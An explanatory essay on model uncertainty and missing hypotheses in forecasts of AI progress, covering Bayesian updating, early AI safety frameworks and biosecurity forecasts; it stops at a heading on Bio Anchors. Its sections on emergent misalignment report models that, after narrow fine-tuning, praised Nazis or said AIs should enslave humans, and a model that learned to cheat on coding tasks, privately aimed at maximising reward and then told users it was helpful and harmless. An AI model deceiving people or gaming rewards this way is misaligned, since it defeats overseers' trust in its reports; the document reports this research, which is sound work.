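# Model uncertainty and missing hypotheses in forecasts of AI progress

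## What it means for a forecast to leave out the truth

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and by when. Governments and companies plan around such estimates, and safety researchers use them to decide which dangers to work on first. The estimates have changed considerably in recent years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, compares two large surveys of AI experts taken one year apart. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

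A revision of that size has several possible explanations. The experts may have had one number wrong, such as the yearly growth in computing power. They may have considered fast progress and judged it unlikely. Or few of them may have thought of the account of AI progress closest to the truth. Doubt about the account itself is called model uncertainty. It is harder to handle than doubt about a number, because the standard method of learning from evidence only shifts confidence among accounts the forecaster has already thought of.

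### A forecast as a weighted list

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that some AI system will pass a certain professional exam within three years. She considers three accounts of how AI progress works. Scores may keep rising with computing power at the past rate, progress may slow because developers run out of text to train on, or AI systems may take over much of AI research and speed it up. She gives these accounts probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the chance of a pass in time is 50% under steady growth, 10% under a slowdown and 90% under a speed-up, her forecast is the weighted average, 42%. The three accounts make up her hypothesis set, which contains every account of how AI progress works to which she gives some probability.

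A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can then answer questions or write code. Training compute is the amount of computation used in training, which forecasters usually count in arithmetic operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A 90% credible interval is a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the forecaster's hypotheses. It includes only the uncertainty within those hypotheses and leaves out, for instance, the chance that the argument behind the forecast is flawed.

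When evidence arrives, the forecaster revises the weights by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability that each hypothesis had beforehand (its prior) by the probability that the evidence would have if that hypothesis were true. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%, and the rescaled numbers are the posterior probabilities. For hypotheses $H_1, \ldots, H_n$ and evidence $E$:

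$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator includes only the hypotheses on the list. The posterior probabilities of those hypotheses therefore add up to one, and a hypothesis can gain probability just because its rivals fit the evidence worse. A hypothesis that is off the list has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever the evidence. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the truth must be "always already partially believed" before the reasoner can come to know it.

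### Doubt about a number and doubt about the model

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, splits a statistical model into two parts: structural assumptions about how quantities relate, and parameters, the numbers whose meaning depends on that structure. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a benchmark score rises by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in training compute. If she is unsure whether that number is 5 or 8, she has parameter uncertainty. If she is unsure whether the score follows this pattern at all, since it might level off or depend just as much on better training methods, she has model uncertainty.

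A forecaster who is unsure of a number can easily replace it with a range and carry the range through to the answer. Bates does this in *Dissolving AI Risk* for the numerical inputs to forecasts of AI catastrophe, and leaves the model's structure for a separate essay. Forecasters tend to leave out their uncertainty about structure. According to Draper, analysts commonly search the data for the single best structure and then calculate as if it were certain, so the resulting interval is often too narrow. He cites a simulation by Adams (1991) of 114 ways of searching for a statistical relationship, run on artificial data that contained none. The p-value, which is the chance of a fit at least this good when no relationship exists, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that picked its explanatory variables automatically, because the search itself made noise look like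 a relationship.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Model uncertainty* uses the financial crisis of 2007 as an example. Many investors had relied on models that assumed economic stability, and better estimates within those models would have helped little once that assumption failed. One common precaution is to run several different models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might develop past human level, recommends this for AI forecasts, along with frequent revision. Using more models covers more possibilities, but the truth may still not be among them.

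### Four ways to miss

The simplest kind of error is a *wrong value*, where the model is right but a number in it is wrong. If scores do rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but the forecaster put that amount at 5 points when it was 8, changing the 5 to an 8 fixes the forecast. Such errors can still be enormous. Sarma and colleagues point out that some AI forecasts use the human brain's computing capacity as an input, and that estimates of this capacity span orders of magnitude.

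A forecaster makes a *wrong weight* error by listing the true hypothesis but judging it unlikely. Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University had 43 economists and energy experts run 10 economic models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the models' prices for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and Draper calculates implied 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. Yet under one of the other 11 scenarios, the models had produced prices similar to those that occurred. Anyone who relied on the reference scenario alone effectively gave the other 11 a weight of zero, which led to the same forecast as leaving them out. This error would have been much easier to fix than an omission, though, because the group had already run the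 other scenarios.

A *missing hypothesis* is a true or nearly true account that a forecaster's set of hypotheses leaves out. Statisticians call such a set misspecified. In *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, the professional forecaster Sempere calls this the grain of truth problem, a name borrowed from game theory. His example is nuclear weapons, which someone in 1900 could hardly have foreseen. He suspects that the problem is common, since one person has far less thinking power than all the people whose actions he is trying to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning, argues more strictly that a reasoner who is part of the world is smaller than the world and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Many causes are more ordinary. *Which misspecifications persist*, a paper in economic theory, lists overconfidence, left-out variables and interactions,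 and equations of the wrong form.

A model that omits a real cause can still fit its data while giving the wrong explanation. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt, gives the example of a model of which drinks people buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include temperature. If some recorded variable happens to rise and fall with temperature, the analyst may wrongly conclude that it makes people prefer cold drinks.

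The last of the four is the *wrong measure*, where the forecast quantity did not track what mattered, even if the forecaster predicted it well. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, separated strong models from weak ones when it was new. Sarma and colleagues give a score of about 43% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. After that, many leading models scored in the high 80s, and a correct forecast of the next score would have given little information about the next model's abilities. The scoring rule can also mislead. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly when only fully correct answers count, but grow smoothly when scored by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but measurements showed they had been 19% slower. A perfect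 forecast of the programmers' reports would have been wrong about whether the tools sped up their work or slowed it down.

### Which omissions count

By the strict definition, nearly every model is misspecified, because every model simplifies. Often this does no harm. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that an analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed measurement errors can still recover the true curve. Gelman and Shalizi say the damage from misspecification can range from none to profound. By their standard, the source of the data should resemble the model closely enough, in the respects that matter to the user, for reasoning from the model to be reliable.

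For forecasts, this suggests judging an omission against the question the forecaster set out to answer. An omission counts as a failure when the answer was wrong by enough to matter (for example, the outcome fell far outside the stated interval or a decision went the wrong way) and the missing account would have corrected it. A forecast of benchmark scores that ignores electricity prices is incomplete, but it fails only if power shortages hold up training and the scores land well below the stated range. A forecast can fail in this sense without anyone being negligent. Draper remarks that people can hardly be faulted for not foreseeing something totally new.

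### Twenty releases

A small example shows why updating does not expose a missing hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster draws a trend line through the benchmark scores of past AI models and asks how often a new model beats it. She considers two hypotheses and gives them equal priors. Under A, a new model beats the line 30% of the time, and under B, 50%. The true rate is 90%, and 18 of the next 20 releases beat the line.

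Each release above the line multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.5/0.3, and each release below it multiplies them by 0.5/0.7. Over the whole record:

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.3}\right)^{18} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.7}\right)^{2} \approx 5{,}024$$

The forecaster started from even odds, and B now has a posterior probability of about 99.98%. She looks nearly certain, and her forecast for the next release has risen from 40% to just under 50%. More evidence can't raise it above 50%, because no hypothesis on her list gives a higher probability.

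B fits the data poorly. If it were true, the chance of 18 or more successes in 20 would be 211 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000. (The similarity to the odds of 5,024 to 1 is a coincidence.) B was favored because A fits even worse, with a chance of about 1 in 26.5 million. Checking the best listed hypothesis against the data in this way can reveal that a better one is missing. Comparing the listed hypotheses with each other cannot, because the ratio between A and B is the same whether or not there is a better explanation outside the list.

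Statisticians call this a check of absolute fit. In the version that Gelman and Shalizi recommend, the analyst simulates many replicas of the data from the fitted model, picks a feature of interest, and sees where the real data fall among the replicas. Of every 100 records simulated under B, about 96 would contain between 6 and 14 releases above the line, so a record with 18 is far outside that range.

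The forecaster needs to choose carefully which feature of the results to check. Under B every exact sequence of 20 results has the same probability, about one in a million, so a sequence's rarity alone is not evidence against B. A check can also miss a problem by using the wrong feature. Suppose the first ten releases had all fallen below the line and the next ten had all beaten it. The total, 10 out of 20, would match what B predicts. But under B the chance of a sequence with no more than one switch between "below" and "above" is only 1 in about 26,000. No fixed rate would fit such results, and the forecaster would need a hypothesis in which the rate changes.

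Small samples limit the method further, because confidence in the best listed hypothesis can build up well before there are enough data to discredit it. After four releases that all beat the line, for example, the posterior for B is already about 89%, but the check shows only a result with a 1 in 16 chance, which is not unlikely enough to cause alarm.

Gelman and Shalizi relied on such checks in their own field. In a study of American elections, Gelman and his co-workers began with a model in which states differed in political leaning but income affected votes equally everywhere. They graphed the survey answers against the fitted curves and saw a poor match. They then used a larger model that let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did this without calculating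 the probability that either model was true.

Some Bayesians reject the whole procedure. Gelman and Shalizi quote Schervish, whose 1995 textbook gives such tests no place in Bayesian statistics and says that an analyst willing to consider other models should add them to the set and update again. The reply is that nobody can write down every model that might be right. In Draper's example, a fully general model of just 10 yes-or-no results needs more than 1,000 separate numbers, far more than 10 results can determine. A forecaster can give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", but it is hard to say what that hypothesis predicts. Both camps recommend adding models to the list. The advantage of the check is that a model can fail it before anyone has thought of a replacement. Physicists knew from anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury that Newtonian physics had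 problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

### Where the posterior settles

More releases would not have helped the forecaster. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, if the truth is not on the list, the posterior becomes confined to the listed hypothesis, or hypotheses, closest to the truth as data accumulate.

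"Closest" has a technical meaning here, the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, write it as the average of $\log(f_0/f)$ over data from the true distribution $f_0$, where $f$ is the hypothesis. It measures how much worse, per observation, the hypothesis predicts than the truth would. When the true rate is $q$ and the hypothetical rate is $p$, it comes to

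$$D(q, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With $q$ at 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37 for B and 0.79 for A. The gap of 0.43 means the odds in favour of B grow by a factor of about 1.5 with each release, on average. After forty releases at the same success rate, the odds would be about 25 million to 1, but the forecast would still be 50%.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in this sense may not be the one with the closest rate. Suppose A were replaced with a hypothesis C, under which every new model beats the line. C's rate of 100% is only ten points from the truth, while B's is forty points away. But the first release below the line is impossible under C, so C's probability would drop to zero and B's would rise to one. The posterior also need not converge. If the true rate were 50% and the list held only 30% and 70%, both would be equally close. A chance surplus of eight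 releases above the line would make the odds almost 900 to 1 for 70%, and a later surplus below it would shift them back toward 30%. Berk's abstract allows for both a closest set with more than one point and a posterior that does not converge.

The classical versions of the result assume independent observations from one unchanging source. Successive AI models fit these assumptions badly because they share methods, data and developers. Ramamoorthi and colleagues cite later work that extends the theory to dependent data, but a forecaster with a few dozen related releases should treat Berk's result as a warning about where their beliefs will tend to go, not as a guide to how fast they will get there.

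*Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that updating still guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions fall only a limited amount behind those of any hypothesis on the list. With equal priors on A and B, the forecaster gave the full record at least half the probability that B did. But this guarantee is only relative to B, which predicted the record poorly. The essay adds that when the truth is off the list, probabilities may be miscalibrated and conclusions about causes may be wrong.

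### Evidence that separates the four

A failed check shows that something is wrong with a forecast, but not which of the four faults caused the failure. The table lists what to look for.

| Way to miss | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Changing one number brings the forecast into line with the outcome and with other data | The number needs changing again each time new data arrive |
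| Wrong weight | A document from before the outcome describes something like it, with a low probability | The description is so vague that many outcomes would have matched |
| Missing hypothesis | Every listed account fails a check of absolute fit, and no earlier document describes what happened | The forecaster had written the idea down and set it aside |
| Wrong measure | The predicted quantity came out about right, while other signs of what mattered moved differently | Several independent measures moved together with the predicted one |

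Unlike a missing hypothesis, a hypothesis with too low a prior can be corrected by evidence, provided enough arrives before anyone has to act. If the forecaster had included the 90% rate at the start with a prior of only 1%, and split the rest evenly between A and B, the same 20 releases would have raised its probability to about 97%.

A wrong value and a missing hypothesis are harder to tell apart. In the release example, the truth differs from B by a single number, so the miss could fairly be called a wrong value. It is a missing hypothesis because the forecaster had ruled out every rate except two. If she had considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the same data would have moved her estimate to about 86%. Steinhardt's picture of a straight line through a curve is closer to the usual difficulty. Each stretch of the curve has its own best line, and no amount of data from one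 stretch gives the right slope for the next. A forecaster who keeps having to raise the slope is probably using the wrong shape.

One surprise is rarely enough to show that a forecast left out the truth. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. Three misses out of three would be a 1 in 1,000 event if the questions were independent, but questions about AI progress tend to share causes, and one unexpected advance can make several forecasts miss at once. Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts of the arrival of human-level AI to score. The judgement has to rest on questions that resolve sooner, and on what forecasters wrote down before they knew the answer. The Stanford oil group had written down all 12 of its scenarios, so Draper could find the one it had neglected.

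## What AI safety researchers expected before and after language models

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. They wrote long accounts of what advanced AI would be like well before anyone had built much of it, so their expectations are easier to check than most. Four of these accounts date from between 2008 and 2019, before language models dominated the field. The useful questions about each are what kind of system the author expected, how and how fast he expected it to arrive, and whether he allowed for what AI companies went on to build, which was one general system trained mainly to predict text.

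### Four early pictures

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky thought an AI might design a smarter AI, which would design a smarter one still, until a single system could take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected slower change, spread over many projects. A writer for Econlib, an economics site, sided with Hanson, arguing that if superintelligence came at all, nobody would get a dramatic lead by being first.

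The two men also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky stressed a few deep insights into how to design a mind, while Hanson stressed a large stock of knowledge gathered piece by piece. Language models have something of both, since a fairly simple design learns from an enormous amount of text, but neither man proposed them. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning, the method behind language models, scaled up and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

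Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He used the term for an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. He considered several routes to it, including copied brains and biological enhancement, but his main warnings concerned artificial agents, systems that choose actions in order to reach a goal. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system of any intelligence could have more or less any goal. He also argued that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom gave no firm date, but he argued that once machines reached roughly human level, they would probably go far beyond it quickly. He also discussed "oracles", systems that only answer questions. A chatbot looks much like an oracle in use, but the category doesn't specify how such a system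 would be built.

Hanson set out his own preferred route in *The Age of Em* (2016). Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer, giving them a digital worker with that person's skills and personality. They could do this without understanding how intelligence works. Hanson expected this within about a century, and thought the economy might then double every month or so. He thought ordinary AI software would take two to four centuries to reach human level, based on what researchers told him about past progress in their own specialties.

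*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued against putting an agent at the center of the picture of advanced AI. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that safety researchers had borrowed an idealized model of a human decision maker and assumed that advanced AI would fit it. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Developers would build many systems, each with a bounded task such as translating documents or designing parts, and one of the services would be developing new services. AI research is also a collection of tasks, so AI could automate it piece by piece, and progress could speed up without any system rewriting itself. Drexler made no assumption about the pace of progress. He thought self-improving agents would be harder to build than services and would add little of value.

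Drexler's chapter on machine translation comes closest to language models. Google's translation software had learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and researchers had trained one version on 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single pair had needed. That version encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they were in. Drexler reasoned that a really good translator would need to know about history, chemistry, sports and human motives, and that it could learn this from very broad text. He also suggested training AI on news, fiction, law and advice columns so that it could predict what people approve of. But the translator he had in mind would use its knowledge only to translate. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, one month after his report came out.

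### Has every framework failed?

Sempere, who gave the example of nuclear weapons in his memo, lists six frameworks for predicting the future of AI or of technology. He writes that they have each failed in turn, though he marks the newest, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), as still to be determined. He faults the oldest, Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), because people adapted to change better than Toffler anticipated.

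Some of Sempere's verdicts are stronger than others. He is plainly right, against *The Age of Em*, that AI did not first arrive through digital copies of specific humans. He also says, against Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that progress has been continuous, with no discrete singularity. That verdict is about two decades early, because Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045.

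Sempere objects that language models turned out to be generalists, whereas Drexler had expected many specialists trading with each other. Four years after his report, Drexler largely accepted this, writing that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought his abstract model fitted well, because companies adapt one general model to many separate jobs, such as translation, coding and medical questions. But he also wrote that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, which weakened his original case more, because he had argued that agents would be harder to build.

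Of Sempere's verdicts, the one on Bostrom now looks the least accurate. He wrote that AI was not a single-minded, fanatical agent, and was so far much more like a tool, such as Google Maps, than an agent, such as James Bond. By 2026, language models were routinely working as agents. Given a goal, they could plan, write and run code, check the results and continue with little supervision. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is partly about AI systems that run their own training experiments without human involvement.

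Today's AI agents, which developers made out of text predictors, often behave inconsistently, whereas readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have expected them to be "single-minded" and "fanatical". Some evidence does support Bostrom, though. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. When someone asked the model about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that humans would not like this. It then answered that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant.

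A more general weakness of the list is that Sempere judges each book by one or two features at one moment, although each made several claims. By the previous section's standard, a gap in a framework counts as a failure only if it spoiled the answer to the question the author was asking.

### Whether the route matters

A defender of Bostrom or Yudkowsky can say that they were asking mainly where AI ends up, rather than how it gets there. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument about their own later work. In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that in many cases the outcome is "more predictable than the pathway". They do not offer the book's extinction story as a prediction, because a chain of plausible choices soon becomes unlikely as a whole. For example, a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before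 it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true as told. The blog post *Book review* retells their comparison with an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can trace every molecule.

This reply answers part of Sempere's criticism. The orthogonality thesis, for example, does not depend on whether the first general AI learned from text. But a claim that all routes end in the same place also covers routes nobody has thought of. Physicists can make such a claim about the ice because they know that heat will flow into it along any path. Suppose a forecaster lists three routes to advanced AI and gives each a 90% chance of ending in disaster. If AI arrives by a fourth route, her 90% carries over only if her argument relied on features that the fourth route shares with the others. Goal-directed planning may be one such feature, now that language models act as agents. Drexler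 argued that much else would not carry over. He thought, for instance, that people could get trustworthy answers from untrusted systems by having diverse systems compete to propose solutions and others compete to find the flaws.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objects that the book's central thesis depends on three questions it has not settled: how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The last question is about the route to that system. So the reply keeps the claim about the endpoint from being refuted, but it also means that decades of surprises along the way can't count as evidence for that claim.

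### A narrow bad habit that spread

A laboratory result from February 2025 tested researchers' understanding much faster. It concerned alignment (getting an AI to act in line with the values and intentions of the people it serves) and fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset).

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the word "risk" was not in the training data. Next, the researchers collected 6,000 requests for ordinary programming help, paired each with an answer that contained a security flaw, and left out any sign that the code was unsafe. They used these examples to fine-tune several models, including GPT-4o, which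 at the time powered most versions of ChatGPT.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15, and when they asked it to rate its own alignment, it answered 40. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they checked whether the model might really be misaligned. They first asked for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. They then asked harmless questions about its wishes or what to do when bored, and some of its answers praised Nazis, recommended dangerous activities or said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

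They then varied the data to find the cause. The misalignment disappeared when they removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when the user in each example had asked for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class. A dataset of numbers with negative associations, such as 666, also produced misalignment. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed misalignment less often, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for code. Evans suggests that weaker models may not recognize what is wrong with giving a trusting user code that has a hidden flaw.

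### The survey before publication

Before releasing the paper, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the real results "highly surprising", particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who published a follow-up study in June 2025, cited the survey as a sign of critical gaps in the understanding of alignment.

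The timing and the decoys are the best parts of this design. After publication, some people said online that they had expected the result, and the survey is evidence against taking those claims at face value. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and a rating of surprise is not a probability, so nobody can score the respondents as they would score forecasters. The respondents also read the idea in the survey instead of coming up with it themselves. Their ratings show that they gave it little weight once it was suggested, but not whether any of them would have thought of it unprompted.

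Other evidence suggests that few would have predicted this kind of generalization. Evans is not aware of any theory or conceptual argument that did, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted it either. He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are tangled together. Some earlier work had come close. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) point to research in which models fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions became toxic, before anyone had named the effect. In 2023, writers on AI forums had discussed a "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. One commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the new result, but his prediction was only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable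 ways, which would have fitted many outcomes.

Evans tentatively explains the result in terms of the assistant character that a chatbot plays. Hardly anyone in the text the model learned from is honest and kind about everything except Python code. A generally malicious assistant is a more familiar type, so playing one may be an easier way for the model to fit the new data. Researchers at OpenAI gave a compatible account, in which a model learns many personas in its original training, and fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice can amplify a misaligned one.

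### How solid the surprise is

Later work made the effect look both more important and less clear. Models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time. The Anthropic experiment with cheating on code was closer to how companies train their models, and the misalignment still spread. Evans also describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff could measure dangerous abilities. These models had some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended and that the employees using them had not noticed.

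*Position* (2026) reports misalignment after training on data with no malicious content. The researchers fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on a taste for toilet humor. They then drew 150 answers to each of 8 standard questions from each model and had another model grade them. Among coherent answers, 54 of the first model's 918 (5.9%) and 47 of the second's 1,039 (4.5%) were graded as misaligned. Earlier work with deliberately insecure code had found a rate of 4.0%. If harmless data give similar rates, either the effect is even broader than the earlier work suggested or the grading picks up something besides misalignment.

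There are reasons to suspect the grading and the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for identical answers shift substantially when the judge or threshold changes, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples were enough to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and the quick correction disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. They did reproduce the misalignment reported in earlier papers, but found it much more sensitive to small features of the data than those papers implied.

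The survey respondents were still wrong, since the behavior they found surprising did occur. But the size of the effect depends on details, and researchers still dispute its cause, which limits what anyone should conclude from the respondents' surprise.

Knowing that narrow training may have broad effects has not made those effects easy to predict. *Alignment Forecasting* introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The forecaster sees the training data and must predict whether a given failure will follow. Leading language models, used as forecasters, were not naturally good at this. A human forecaster can now add the hypothesis to her list, but it will not help her much until she knows which training has which effects.

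### Virologists, superforecasters and a test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the second test of expert expectations, a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters gave dates and probabilities. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

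The researchers asked experts to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. If AI reached that level, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times higher.

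Most experts thought that AI would reach the abilities in the study between 2030 and 2040, and most participants did not expect it to match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then tested current systems and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team as of April 2025. AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long-form questions about biological threats. The forecasts were at least five years too late on an ability that the forecasters thought would multiply the danger by five. The finding held for later models, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists expert-level performance among current abilities in its review for the winter of 2025–26.

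An error of this size matters for planning. In a related scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. Governments that expected the dangerous abilities in the 2030s would have had little reason to hurry with such rules.

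A later study in the same field found that experts have also overestimated AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, with very little instruction. One group had internet access, and the other also had language models from the summer of 2025, some with safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

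| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. These small numbers are consistent with a modest benefit from AI, since a true success rate of 10% would produce 4 or fewer successes about one time in ten. They nearly rule out the median forecast, because a true rate of 27% would produce a result this low only about once in a million trials.

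Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the laboratory work best. They greatly overestimated how many novices could succeed without AI. That part of their error had nothing to do with AI progress, but it doesn't explain the whole error. The median forecaster expected AI to multiply success by 2.25. Applied to the true baseline of 6.6%, that multiplier would still have given a forecast of about 15% for the AI group, almost three times the actual result.

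Other research suggests where the rest of the error came from. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says novices with AI also did better than trained experts on several benchmarks. Answering questions about an experiment and carrying it out by hand seem to be quite different abilities, and in 2025 AI helped novices much more with the first.

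### Sorting the surprises

The table applies the four ways to miss from the previous section. It leaves out Bostrom's picture of a goal-directed agent because Sempere called that picture a failure before the outcome was clear.

| Surprise | Way to miss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software reached broad ability, and no one has emulated a brain | Wrong weight | Hanson had considered software and put it centuries away |
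| One text-trained system does many different jobs | Missing hypothesis | None of the four accounts describes it |
| Narrow bad training spreads to general behavior | Missing hypothesis for the field, wrong weight for the survey's respondents | No known theory predicted it, and the respondents rated it surprising when they saw it |
| AI matched top virologists by April 2025 | Wrong weight | The forecasters considered exactly this outcome and judged an early date unlikely |
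| AI gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory | Wrong value for the baseline, probably wrong measure for the rest | Forecasters overrated unaided novices, and skill at answering questions did not carry over to lab work |

Drexler is the hardest to classify. He had written about training on very broad text, internal representations of meaning, and models that learn human approval from books and news, so a generous reader could say that he had the right hypothesis and gave it too little weight. But he never combined these ideas into one system that could do all the jobs, and his later statement that the technology had diverged from anything he anticipated suggests that he lacked the hypothesis.

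Participants in the virology forecast may have weighted the possibilities wrongly because they had an outdated idea of what AI could already do. In its heading for the result, the institute wrote that experts are underestimating *current* AI abilities. If so, their views on the speed of progress could still have been sound. Showing them the latest test scores would have fixed much of the error, and would have been much easier than inventing a new theory.

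The problem of the wrong measure also affects the risk estimates. Experts in the first study had said that if AI matched the top virology team, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. AI had passed that threshold by the time Parry and colleagues surveyed their own panel. Yet the panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, on a slightly broader definition that also counted economic damage, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial results. The two studies surveyed different people, so the comparison is loose, but it looks as though experts found the test score less alarming once AI had reached it than they had expected to.

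## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, became the leading forecast of AI timelines in the early 2020s. Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. She defined transformative AI roughly as AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She calculated her dates from a chain of stated inputs, which anyone can compare with what happened. The biosecurity experts gave their dates as judgments, so it is hard to trace where those dates went wrong.

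### From a brain to a date

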